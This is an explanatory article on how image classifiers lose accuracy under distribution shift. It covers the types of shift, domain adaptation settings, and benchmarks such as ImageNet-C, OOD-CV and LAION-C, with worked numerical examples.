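# Image classifiers under distribution shift without target labels: domain adaptation, transfer and their limits

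## Classifying images from a new domain without labels for it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as car, bus, motorbike and train. Engineers usually build one by training a neural network on pictures that people have labelled. Suppose those pictures are clear daytime photographs of vehicles, but the classifier has to label vehicles in falling snow, in drawings, or half hidden behind hedges and pedestrians. Nobody has labelled any pictures of these kinds. The classifier still returns an answer for each one, but more of the answers are wrong. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a standard network on ten kinds of object, including the four vehicles above. Its accuracy fell from 83.9% on ordinary photographs to 71.5% in unusual weather and 58.5% under partial occlusion.

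The obvious remedy is to label some snowy pictures and train again, but this is often too expensive. Hundreds of thousands of wildlife cameras are running worldwide, and people have labelled the images from only a small subset of them (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*). Hospitals likewise accumulate tissue slides routinely, while each label takes an expert pathologist's time. Since unlabelled pictures of the new kind are plentiful, the practical question is how much of the lost accuracy they can help recover.

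### From pixels to a class

A modern classifier has two parts. The backbone, typically a network with many layers, turns the pixels of an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features. The second part, often called the head, uses those features to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. In the simplest head, each class has one weight per feature, and its score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

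A toy classifier with two features shows how a shift can cause an error. Its score for "car" is the first feature, and its score for "bus" is twice the second. A daytime photograph of a car with features (3, 1) scores 3 for car and 2 for bus, which the usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns into a 73% probability for "car". If snow covers the car's outline and lowers the first feature to 1.5, the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the classifier outputs "bus" with a probability of 62%. The head is unchanged, but the snow has moved the features across a boundary that the head learned from other pictures.

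Training sets the weights of both parts to make the average loss on the labelled images small, where the loss penalises giving the correct class a low probability. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, distinguishes this average, the empirical risk, from the average loss over the whole population of images, which is what we want to be small. Connecting the two requires assuming that the training images and the future images are independent draws from the same distribution. Under this assumption, a test on fresh images shows how well the classifier is likely to do on future ones. If it gets 840 of 1,000 right, its estimated accuracy is 84%, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the distribution the test images came from, so a low error on daytime photographs doesn't show that the classifier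 will work on photographs taken in snow.

Much larger training sets have not removed the problem. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, can classify images without hand-labelled examples of each class. It turns the image and phrases such as "a photo of a bus" into lists of numbers of equal length, then picks the class whose phrase best matches the image. In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested one of the smaller CLIP models on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. Its accuracy averaged 24.5%, ranging from 54.1% on images with altered brightness to 11.1% on images with random pixel noise. Their adaptation method raised the average to 32.2%.

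### Source, target and the ways they differ

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over images x and labels y. This distribution determines which images occur, how often, and with which labels. The source domain supplies the labelled training images, here the daytime photographs. The target domain, on which the classifier has to work, supplies only images. A nuisance is any factor, such as weather, pose, texture, surroundings or occlusion, that changes how an object looks without changing its class.

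Both domains have the same list of classes. Detecting images of unknown classes is a separate problem, in which a classifier should report that an image of a tractor, for example, belongs to none of the listed classes. Another separate problem is adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels that an attacker computes to cause an error.

No method can work without some assumption about how the source and target are related. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the images stay the same but every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". Unlabelled images cannot reveal this change. Researchers therefore distinguish shifts by what stays fixed, using two ways to factor the joint distribution of images x and labels y. Drawing an image and then its label gives p(x) times p(y | x), while drawing a class and then an image of that class gives p(y) times p(x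 | y).

**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y | x). The distribution of images changes, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. Suppose 90% of source images show clear weather and 10% show snow, while in the target 20% are clear and 80% are snowy. A classifier that is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of snowy ones scores 92.5% on the source (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70) and 75% on the target (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70).

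The standard correction is to retrain with each source image weighted by how much more common its kind is in the target. Here a snowy image gets a weight of 8 (0.8 divided by 0.1) and a clear one about 0.22. The weights can be estimated without target labels by training a second classifier to tell source images from target images. The correction fails when the source contains no snow, because the weight for snowy images is then infinite. Collecting more images from the same two domains does not help. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains that a learner with unlimited samples knows both image distributions in full but has labels only in the region where source images occur. Photographs and drawings hardly overlap, so methods for such shifts work on features instead of reweighting images.

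**Label shift** changes the class proportions, p(y), but not the appearance of each class, p(x | y). *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of motorbikes, which are more common in Taipei than in Tokyo. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose motorbikes make up 10% of the source and 50% of the target, the rest are cars, and the classifier recognises 95% of cars and 60% of motorbikes. Its accuracy drops from 91.5% on the source to 77.5% on the target, although each class looks the same in both.

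Unlabelled images can reveal this kind of shift. If q is the unknown share of motorbikes in the target, the classifier labels a share 0.6q + 0.05(1 − q) of the images "motorbike". If that share is 32.5%, q is 50%. The new proportions change the best way to classify an ambiguous image. A blurred shape that is three times as typical of motorbikes as of cars has a 25% chance of being a motorbike in the source and a 75% chance in the target, so the best label changes from "car" to "motorbike".

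Under covariate shift p(y | x) stays fixed, whereas under label shift p(x | y) does. Both conditions can hold at once if every image has one unambiguous label. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) warns against treating the two shifts as symmetric, because the target images can be inspected under covariate shift, but the target class proportions are unknown under label shift and have to be inferred.

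**Conditional shift** changes p(x | y), the appearance of the classes, while their proportions stay the same. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) defined it in this form. Suppose a classifier separates cars from buses, which are equally common, by a single feature that measures how much of the picture is brightly lit. By day, car scores are spread evenly between 1 and 3 and bus scores between 5 and 7, so a cut-off at 4 separates them perfectly. After dark, headlights and lit windows add 3 to every score. Cars now score between 4 and 6 and buses between 8 and 10, so the old cut-off classifies every vehicle as a bus and accuracy falls to 50%.

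Whether unlabelled images can repair this depends on how we assume the classes have moved. The average score has risen from 4 to 7. If both classes moved by the same amount, raising the cut-off by 3, to 7, makes it perfect again. But suppose that night had instead dimmed the buses to between 4 and 6 and brightened the cars to between 8 and 10. The unlabelled scores would be identical, and the new cut-off would misclassify every vehicle. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) states more generally that the appearance of each class in the target domain is not identifiable without further constraints, but becomes so under restricted changes such as a shift and rescaling of the features. Real scenes may not meet such restrictions. Liu and colleagues observe that at night a street lamp sparkles while a pedestrian darkens, so each class changes differently.

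Class proportions and appearances can also change together. If 80% of the night-time vehicles are buses, the average score is 8.2, and raising the cut-off by the increase in the average misclassifies a tenth of the buses. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) tries to allow for both changes while keeping the problem solvable. It lets the density of images within a class change between domains, provided it changes by the same function of the image for every class.

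These categories overlap. A table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists p(x | y) among the distributions that change under covariate shift. For example, snow doesn't change the correct label of any photograph, so it is a covariate shift at the level of pixels, but it does change how cars look as a class. This becomes a problem when a backbone gives a snowy car the features that a bus had in daylight, because the same features then correspond to a different class. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that forcing the features of two domains to coincide can cause this.

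### What each setting may use

Methods also differ in what they have to work with, and a comparison between them means little until that is clear.

| Setting | Source data during adaptation | Target images | When the model is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled images, often from several source domains | None | Before deployment, once |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) | Labelled images | An unlabelled collection, used alongside the source images | Before deployment |
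| Source-free adaptation | Only the model trained on them | An unlabelled collection, used for as many passes as needed | After source training, before the final predictions |
| Test-time adaptation | Only the model trained on them | The unlabelled test images, as they arrive | While it is classifying |

For the vehicle classifier, domain generalisation means preparing for snow without seeing any of the target's snowy pictures, perhaps by training on photographs from several cities. In UDA, unlabelled snowy pictures are available during training. In source-free adaptation, the snowy pictures are available but the original daytime photographs are not. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lists bandwidth, privacy and profit as reasons why a model may be distributed without its training data, and adds that processing the source images again may take too much computation. With medical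 images, privacy alone can be enough to prevent the data from being shared.

Test-time adaptation is the most restrictive setting because predictions are due before all the images have arrived. Liang and colleagues distinguish two versions. A method can adapt to each small batch separately and then reset, or it can process a stream, seeing each batch once and keeping what it learned from earlier ones. Their survey also uses "test-time adaptation" to include the source-free setting, a usage common enough to cause confusion.

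Some methods don't fit any single row. Test-time training, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own approach, updates the model during testing, but it first requires adding a task to the source training that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Someone who receives a finished model therefore can't use this method. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) names a further setting, "source-fully-free", in which even the source-trained model is unavailable and there is only the target data.

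No row of the table includes a target label. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021) explain in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* why even a few must be excluded. A researcher with a few labelled target images could use them to check which method works best, but would do better to train on them, and that would be a different and easier problem. Without any target labels, nobody can measure target accuracy while building the model.

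### The source-only baseline and the labelled upper bound

Researchers who do hold target labels back for scoring compare each method with two reference models. The source-only model trains on the labelled source images and goes to the target unchanged. The fully labelled model trains with true labels for the target domain, and so indicates what the missing labels are worth. A method's achievement is the part of the distance between them that it covers:

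(adapted − source-only) ÷ (fully labelled − source-only)

Sagawa and colleagues tested six adaptation methods on classifying land use from satellite images. The labelled images date from before 2013, the test images from later years, and the score is accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. The source-only model reached 34.8%, the best adaptation method 37.8%, and the fully labelled model 58.7%. The best method closed 3 points of the almost 24-point gap between the source-only and fully labelled models, about an eighth. Four of the six methods scored below the source-only model.

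The baseline should be trained as carefully as the adaptation method it is compared with. In the same study's tumour-detection task, which transfers a classifier between hospitals, a plain source-only model scored 70.8%. Training it with data augmentation, a routine technique that randomly alters copies of the source images, raised that to 82.0% without any target images. An adaptation method called CORAL, also trained with augmentation, scored 77.9%, which is about seven points above the plain model but four below the augmented one, the fair comparison. Musgrave and colleagues also found that a source-only model could beat an adaptation method on Office31, a standard benchmark of office objects. Their source-only model averaged 81.3%, while the adaptation method ADDA reached 76.2% even though they had tuned it using target labels.

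A model trained on labelled target data gives only a rough upper bound on how well adapted models can perform. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, adapted classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from one collection of brain scans to another. Source-only training reached 88.2%, training on labelled target scans 90.9%, and the best adapted model 93.2%. This may be partly because the adapted models had more data, since the target collection holds only 391 scans and they also had labels for 421 source scans. It is also partly because the researchers used target labels to pick the best of a large pool of adapted models. Over all eleven of their transfer tasks, the target-trained models did better, as is usual, averaging 87.5% against 84.5% for the best adapted models.

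## How robustness is benchmarked, from ImageNet-C to OOD-CV and LAION-C

Measuring a loss of accuracy requires labelled images from the target domain, even when the method being tested may not use the labels. The easiest way to get them is to corrupt photographs that already have labels, since a picture of a frog still shows a frog after noise is added. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this with ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class collection of labelled photographs for training and testing classifiers. Their test set, ImageNet-C, became the usual benchmark, and most later test sets were designed to address one of its weaknesses.

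### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Three add noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four imitate weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million test images in total. Where possible, the corruption also varies from image to image, for example with a different fog cloud in each. Researchers may train classifiers on clean ImageNet and on other data, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions. They supply four more, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for tuning methods.

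Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wide use of deep learning in vision, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities, but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error (CE) is

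CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet]

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can lower its mCE just by making fewer mistakes on all images, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

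relative CE(c) = [sum over s of (E(s, c) − clean error)] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet, with AlexNet's clean error]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

The two scores can differ widely for the same network. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's average error is 88.6% and that of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is about 70.9%. This gives ResNet-50 a corruption error of 80%, clearly better than AlexNet. On clean images, their errors are 43.5% and 23.9% respectively. The noise therefore adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error and 47.0 to ResNet-50's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 104%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

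The same happens over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". Their figures imply that corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to about 21% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of between 35 and 37 points for each network.

That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, so robustness did improve by that measure. The relative score also gives a lot of weight to corruptions that affect AlexNet relatively little. JPEG compression lowers AlexNet's accuracy by 17 points and ResNet-50's by about 23. This is one of the smaller losses for both networks, yet it gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 132%, its second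 worst. Some other networks of the time did improve on the relative score. ResNeXt-50, a variant whose clean error is within a point of ResNet-50's, had a relative mCE of 88.6%, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 80.1%.

Many later papers leave out the AlexNet baseline and report plain accuracy, often only at the highest severity, as *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) does. Two ImageNet-C scores may therefore not be comparable.

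### Test sets of real images

A program can blur a photograph of a car but cannot easily turn the car on its side or give it an unusual shape, so researchers have to collect new pictures for such changes. The table compares seven collections. The first four are test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and their image counts come from the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025). The other three are adaptation sets, in which the same classes appear in two or more domains, so one domain can serve as the labelled source and another as the unlabelled target.

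| Collection | How its makers built it | Size | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from Flickr, selected by a procedure close to ImageNet's own | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | Small and unintended differences in selection |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs, keeping only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Odd scenes and other hard cases, with no single nuisance |
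| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Style and material |
| ObjectNet | Household objects that paid workers photographed at home, following instructions on rotation, viewpoint and background | 50,000 images, 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Pose, viewpoint and background |
| Office-Home | Pictures of everyday objects, mostly from web searches | About 15,500 images, 65 classes | Four domains: art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs |
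| DomainNet | Web searches for a class name plus a style, and drawings from an online game | About 600,000 images, 345 classes | Six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches |
| VisDA-2017 | Computer renderings of 3D models as source, cropped photographs as the usual target | About 152,000 renderings and 55,000 photographs, 12 classes | Synthetic to real |

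Office-Home's four domains give 12 ordered pairs of source and target, and DomainNet's six give 30, while VisDA-2017 is normally used in one direction only. A method's average over these pairs mixes easy transfers with hard ones. The domains are mostly styles that somebody chose to collect. The satellite and tumour tasks in the previous section come from WILDS 2.0, a benchmark built around shifts that arise in practice.

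How a test set was built limits what its scores mean. ResNet-50 does very badly on ImageNet-A because the test set excludes every image it classified correctly. Its score there therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail on natural photographs, although Zhao and colleagues note that the remaining images also cause large performance drops in other networks. By contrast, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that ImageNetV2 should in theory not differ from the original test set, yet models do somewhat worse on it.

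The strongest models have made large gains on all four ImageNet variants. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a backbone of that name, lists scores for a 22-billion-parameter network trained on billions of labelled images. The network scores 89.5% on ImageNet's validation images, 83.2% on ImageNetV2, 83.8% on ImageNet-A, 74.3% on ObjectNet and 94.3% on ImageNet-R. ImageNet-R has only a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, so the higher score on it doesn't mean that sculptures are easier to recognise than photographs.

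### OOD-CV: one nuisance at a time

A classifier's low score on ObjectNet or DomainNet's sketches doesn't show which change caused the failure, because several nuisance factors change together. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) set out to collect real pictures in which only one nuisance factor is unusual.

OOD-CV builds on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs annotated with each object's class, 3D pose and bounding box (the rectangle that encloses it). It keeps ten of the twelve classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. The researchers dropped bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual examples of them. They searched the web for a class name combined with a word likely to turn up something odd, such as "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman", then checked the results by hand and discarded pictures with more than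 one unusual factor.

Pose and shape needed a different approach because PASCAL3D+ already contains a wide range of both. The researchers used its annotations to split the collection so that the poses and shapes in the test set do not occur in the training set, and added pictures from the web. Three annotators also removed training images that looked too much like the test images. An "unusual" pose in OOD-CV is therefore one that is absent from this training set, not necessarily one that is rare in the world. Such poses may well appear in ImageNet, on which the classifiers were pretrained.

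The first version of OOD-CV had 2,632 newly collected images and covered five nuisances: shape, pose, texture, context and weather. For OOD-CV-v2, Zhao and colleagues added searches in Chinese on Baidu and a sixth nuisance, occlusion. Its classification test set has 3,887 ordinary images and 13,762 OOD images.

| Nuisance | Test images |
|---|---|
| Occlusion | 5,779 |
| Shape | 2,250 |
| Context | 1,643 |
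| Pose | 1,426 |
| Texture | 1,382 |
| Weather | 1,282 |

The researchers made the occluded images by cutting people, animals and plants out of another photo collection, MS-COCO, and pasting them over ordinary pictures until they covered 40–60% of the object and 20–40% of its surroundings. A pasted dog has the wrong lighting and sharp edges, and it may float in mid-air. The fall to 58.5% accuracy under occlusion, quoted in the previous section, therefore measures the effect of cut-outs, and real obstructions could be easier or harder for classifiers. These images make up 42% of the OOD total, so overall OOD accuracy depends heavily on them. The test set is also uneven, with 1,804 occluded cars but only 12 sofas and 15 dining tables in unusual weather.

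For classification, Zhao and colleagues also crop each image to the object's bounding box so that it contains one main object. This gives the classifier help it would not have in use, where nobody has drawn a box. Cropping also removes much of the background, so the context test probably understates how much unusual surroundings can mislead a classifier that receives the whole image.

### CNS-Bench: nuisances of adjustable strength

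OOD-CV does not grade its weather images by severity, for example from a few snowflakes to a car buried in snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built such a scale in *CNS-Bench* using Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. They first adjusted the model's internal representation of each class name so that the generated images looked more like ImageNet's. Before any nuisance was added, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scored 74% on these images, against 68% on images generated from ordinary text prompts.

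For each combination of class and nuisance, they then trained a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the generator's weights. With a snow adapter, the generator runs with weights θ + sΔ, where θ is the original weights and Δ is the changes that add snow, so raising s makes the scene snowier. The adapter is off for the first quarter of the generation steps, which fix the picture's layout, so the object stays in roughly the same place as the snow thickens. The benchmark has 14 nuisances, eight of them styles (such as cartoon, painting and tattoo) and six of them weather or airborne dust. It contains 192,168 images covering 100 ImageNet classes, divided equally among six strengths including zero.

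A strong nuisance can destroy the object, which makes the label wrong. Dünkel and colleagues remove such images with four automatic checks, two comparing the image with a text description and two comparing it with the version at strength zero. They discard an image if at least two checks reject it. On hand-labelled examples, this removed 88% of the images that no longer showed their class and 12% of the good ones. A filter based on CLIP's text matching alone removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard, so discarding them made classifiers look more robust than they were.

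A continuous scale makes it possible to record each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulate gradually under snow, but under the cartoon style many occur at about the same strength, 1.5, possibly because the classifier starts predicting "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the strength, which a test at a single strength would not show. A plain vision transformer (ViT), a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches, outperformed its rivals on lightly painted images and fell behind on heavily painted ones.

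Dünkel and colleagues also used their generator to check OOD-CV. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's training images classified about 95% of the generated weather images correctly up to strength 1.5. Accuracy fell at higher strengths but stayed above the network's accuracy on OOD-CV's real weather photographs. Dünkel and colleagues take this as a sign that OOD-CV's nuisances are not fully separated, and that the real photographs also differ in size, quality and noise. This is plausible because the photographs came from web searches. But the generated images might also just be easier, with milder weather or more typical objects, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that generated images introduce biases of their own.

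### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Whether a corruption is out of distribution depends on the training images. ImageNet contains few snowy or badly compressed pictures, so a classifier trained on it has to generalise to do well on ImageNet-C. Such pictures are common on the web, however. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Other researchers have found a similar overlap for test sets of sketches and other styles. A model trained on such a collection may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its training images included similar corruptions, rather than because it can handle new ones.

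Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, using six distortions artificial enough to be rare even on the web. Each distortion has five levels, as in ImageNet-C, and the hardest is meant to reduce either people or a mid-sized vision transformer to guessing. To make the task feasible for people, they merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and tool, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 6%. They took 273 photographs of each broad class from the ImageNet validation set and applied every distortion at every level, which gives 131,040 distorted images.

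The LAION-C paper uses two measurements to show that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The first is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises the features of each image collection by their mean and covariance and computes how far apart the summaries are. With features from a CLIP model, the distance is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second is difficulty, since modern models' scores level off on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes but remain low and widely spread on LAION-C.

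Neither measurement is conclusive. Part of both distances presumably comes from ordinary differences between ImageNet photographs and web images, and a test can be hard because it destroys information rather than because it is unfamiliar. Measuring how much of a web-trained model's ImageNet-C score is due to exposure would require retraining the model without the blurred and noisy pictures. But the search does establish that we can no longer assume these corruptions are new to the model.

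Li and colleagues tested whether LAION-C's distortions destroy too much information for images to be classified. They fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on LAION, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Most of the images therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. The Stickers gain is less certain because the paper's results by level average 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after. The researchers fine-tuned on the distortions only to find out what accuracy was achievable, since doing so defeats the purpose of the test.

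They then compared 58 vision models and two general-purpose chat models from 2024 with 19 people. Each participant saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. "Best model" and "best person" are the top scorers on each distortion. The ResNet-50 was trained with a modern recipe.

| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | ResNet-50 | Best model | Average person | Best person |
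|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 53.6% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws it in short, bent line segments | 18.8% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts blocks sideways and separates the colour channels | 20.8% | 78.2% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4% | 98.6% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
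| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with circles, stars and squares | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers it with small patches from other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |

Models with similar scores on ImageNet can have very different scores on LAION-C. EVA-G, a very large transformer and the overall leader, scores 89.8% on ordinary ImageNet images and 67.5% on LAION-C, while ResNet-50 scores 81.2% and 19.9%. The chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1% and 50.2% on LAION-C.

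Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich had called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the time "decidedly subhuman". The table supports the newer conclusion, but unevenly. People lead by about four points on Mosaic and are level with the models on Glitched, while the models lead by wide margins on the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The human sample is also small. Each participant worked on only two of the six distortions, so the best human score on each comes from a group of about six students.

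The models also succeed in a different way from people. At the highest level the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify it from scraps of background. Their mistakes differ too. Li and colleagues compare two observers using κ = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e), where p is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of images by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so if they agree on 70%, κ is 0.375. Between models and people κ stayed below about 0.45, where 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. A model can therefore exceed human accuracy on these distortions and still fail on pictures that a person finds easy.

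### Scores and test sets from 2026

Yang and colleagues tested a mid-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet against LAION-C's distortions at the middle level, 3. Their task was more demanding, since scores as low as 0.1% imply a choice among all 1,000 classes instead of 16. Without adaptation, the model scored 16.2%, compared with 49.8% on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The best test-time adaptation method they compared, their own, raised the LAION-C score to 26.3%. Tent, an older method, gained eight points on ImageNet-C but reduced the LAION-C score to below 1%, which shows that a method that helps on familiar corruptions can severely reduce accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

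For two recent benchmarks, ImageNet-ES and its successor ES Diverse, researchers displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen or printed them, then photographed them again under controlled conditions, with 54 conditions for the screen and 162 for the prints. Such tests include real sensors and light, but each new condition takes physical work. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether easily generated synthetic corruptions could show which pictures are worth photographing again.

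One study ran 44 classifiers on 1,000 pictures, applying nine types of corruption to each picture at two severities. Among the pictures that a classifier got right when clean, it ranked as riskiest those whose correct class had the lowest average probability under corruption. Photographing only the riskiest fifth would have found 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions are therefore still of some use in predicting physical failures. The ranking needs the true label of every picture, so it can help plan a test but can't help choose a model for a target domain that has no labels.

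## What weather, occlusion, pose and style do to a classifier

Each OOD-CV photograph has only one unusual factor, so the test set shows how much each nuisance lowers accuracy. Zhao and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on 8,532 ordinary pictures of the ten object classes, and tested it on the six nuisances in OOD-CV-v2. They did the same with MobileNetV3, a smaller network for devices with little computing power.

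| Test images | ResNet-50 | Points lost | MobileNetV3 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | – | 79.5% | – |
| Unusual pose | 76.1% | 7.8 | 71.3% | 8.2 |
| Unusual weather | 71.5% | 12.4 | 64.7% | 14.8 |
| Unusual shape | 68.7% | 15.2 | 64.3% | 15.2 |
| Unusual texture | 67.6% | 16.3 | 62.3% | 17.2 |
| Unusual context | 65.1% | 18.8 | 60.2% | 19.3 |
| Occlusion | 58.5% | 25.4 | 53.2% | 26.3 |

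The nuisances rank in the same order of harm for both networks, but that order depends on which photographs the researchers collected. In the first version of OOD-CV, Zhao and colleagues found that weather reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy the most (16.0 points) and context the least (6.5). In the larger second collection, context became the second most harmful nuisance. A caption in the second paper still lists weather as the most harmful for classifiers, but the paper's table contradicts it.

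The mix of classes also differs between the test sets. Chairs make up 26% of the unusual-shape images but 8% of the ordinary ones. If chairs are harder to recognise than trains, part of the 15-point loss comes from label shift rather than shape.

### Two nuisances at once

Zhao and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 on pictures that combine an unusual pose or shape with a second nuisance. When both pose and context are unusual, accuracy is 43.5%, which is lower than we would expect if the two nuisances caused errors independently. An unusual pose alone leaves 90.7% of the ordinary accuracy (76.1 ÷ 83.9) and an unusual context alone leaves 77.6%, so together they would leave 70.4%, an accuracy of 59.0%. Adding the two losses instead predicts 57.3%. The table repeats the first calculation for all eight combinations.

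| Combination | Expected if independent | Measured | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and context | 59.0% | 43.5% | 15.5 |
| Pose and texture | 61.3% | 47.1% | 14.2 |
| Pose and weather | 64.9% | 51.4% | 13.5 |
| Pose and occlusion | 53.1% | 40.1% | 13.0 |
| Shape and occlusion | 47.9% | 36.7% | 11.2 |
| Shape and weather | 58.5% | 48.3% | 10.2 |
| Shape and texture | 55.4% | 45.7% | 9.7 |
| Shape and context | 53.3% | 44.0% | 9.3 |

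Accuracy is lower than expected for every combination of nuisances, and the largest shortfalls involve pose, which does the least harm on its own. This may be because the right class can lead by enough to withstand one disturbance but not two. Suppose "car" leads "bus" by 1 point, and an odd pose and an odd context each reduce that lead by 0.7 points. Both together would change the answer to "bus", though either alone would not.

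The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the pictures with two nuisances are different photographs from those with one and may be harder for other reasons. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the first version of OOD-CV, all six combinations fell short of the same prediction, but only by 3 to 10 points.

### Texture, or just small details?

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layer slides small filters over the image, each responding to a simple local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas. A network trained on ImageNet may not need to detect whole outlines, though its later layers could in principle do so. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) cites networks whose features each cover at most 9 by 9 pixels. These networks still had the right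 class among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and CNNs classify an image by its shape or its texture when the two disagree. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the local patterns of another while keeping its layout recognisable. They made 1,280 such images from 16 classes, including a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to ten people and four CNNs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

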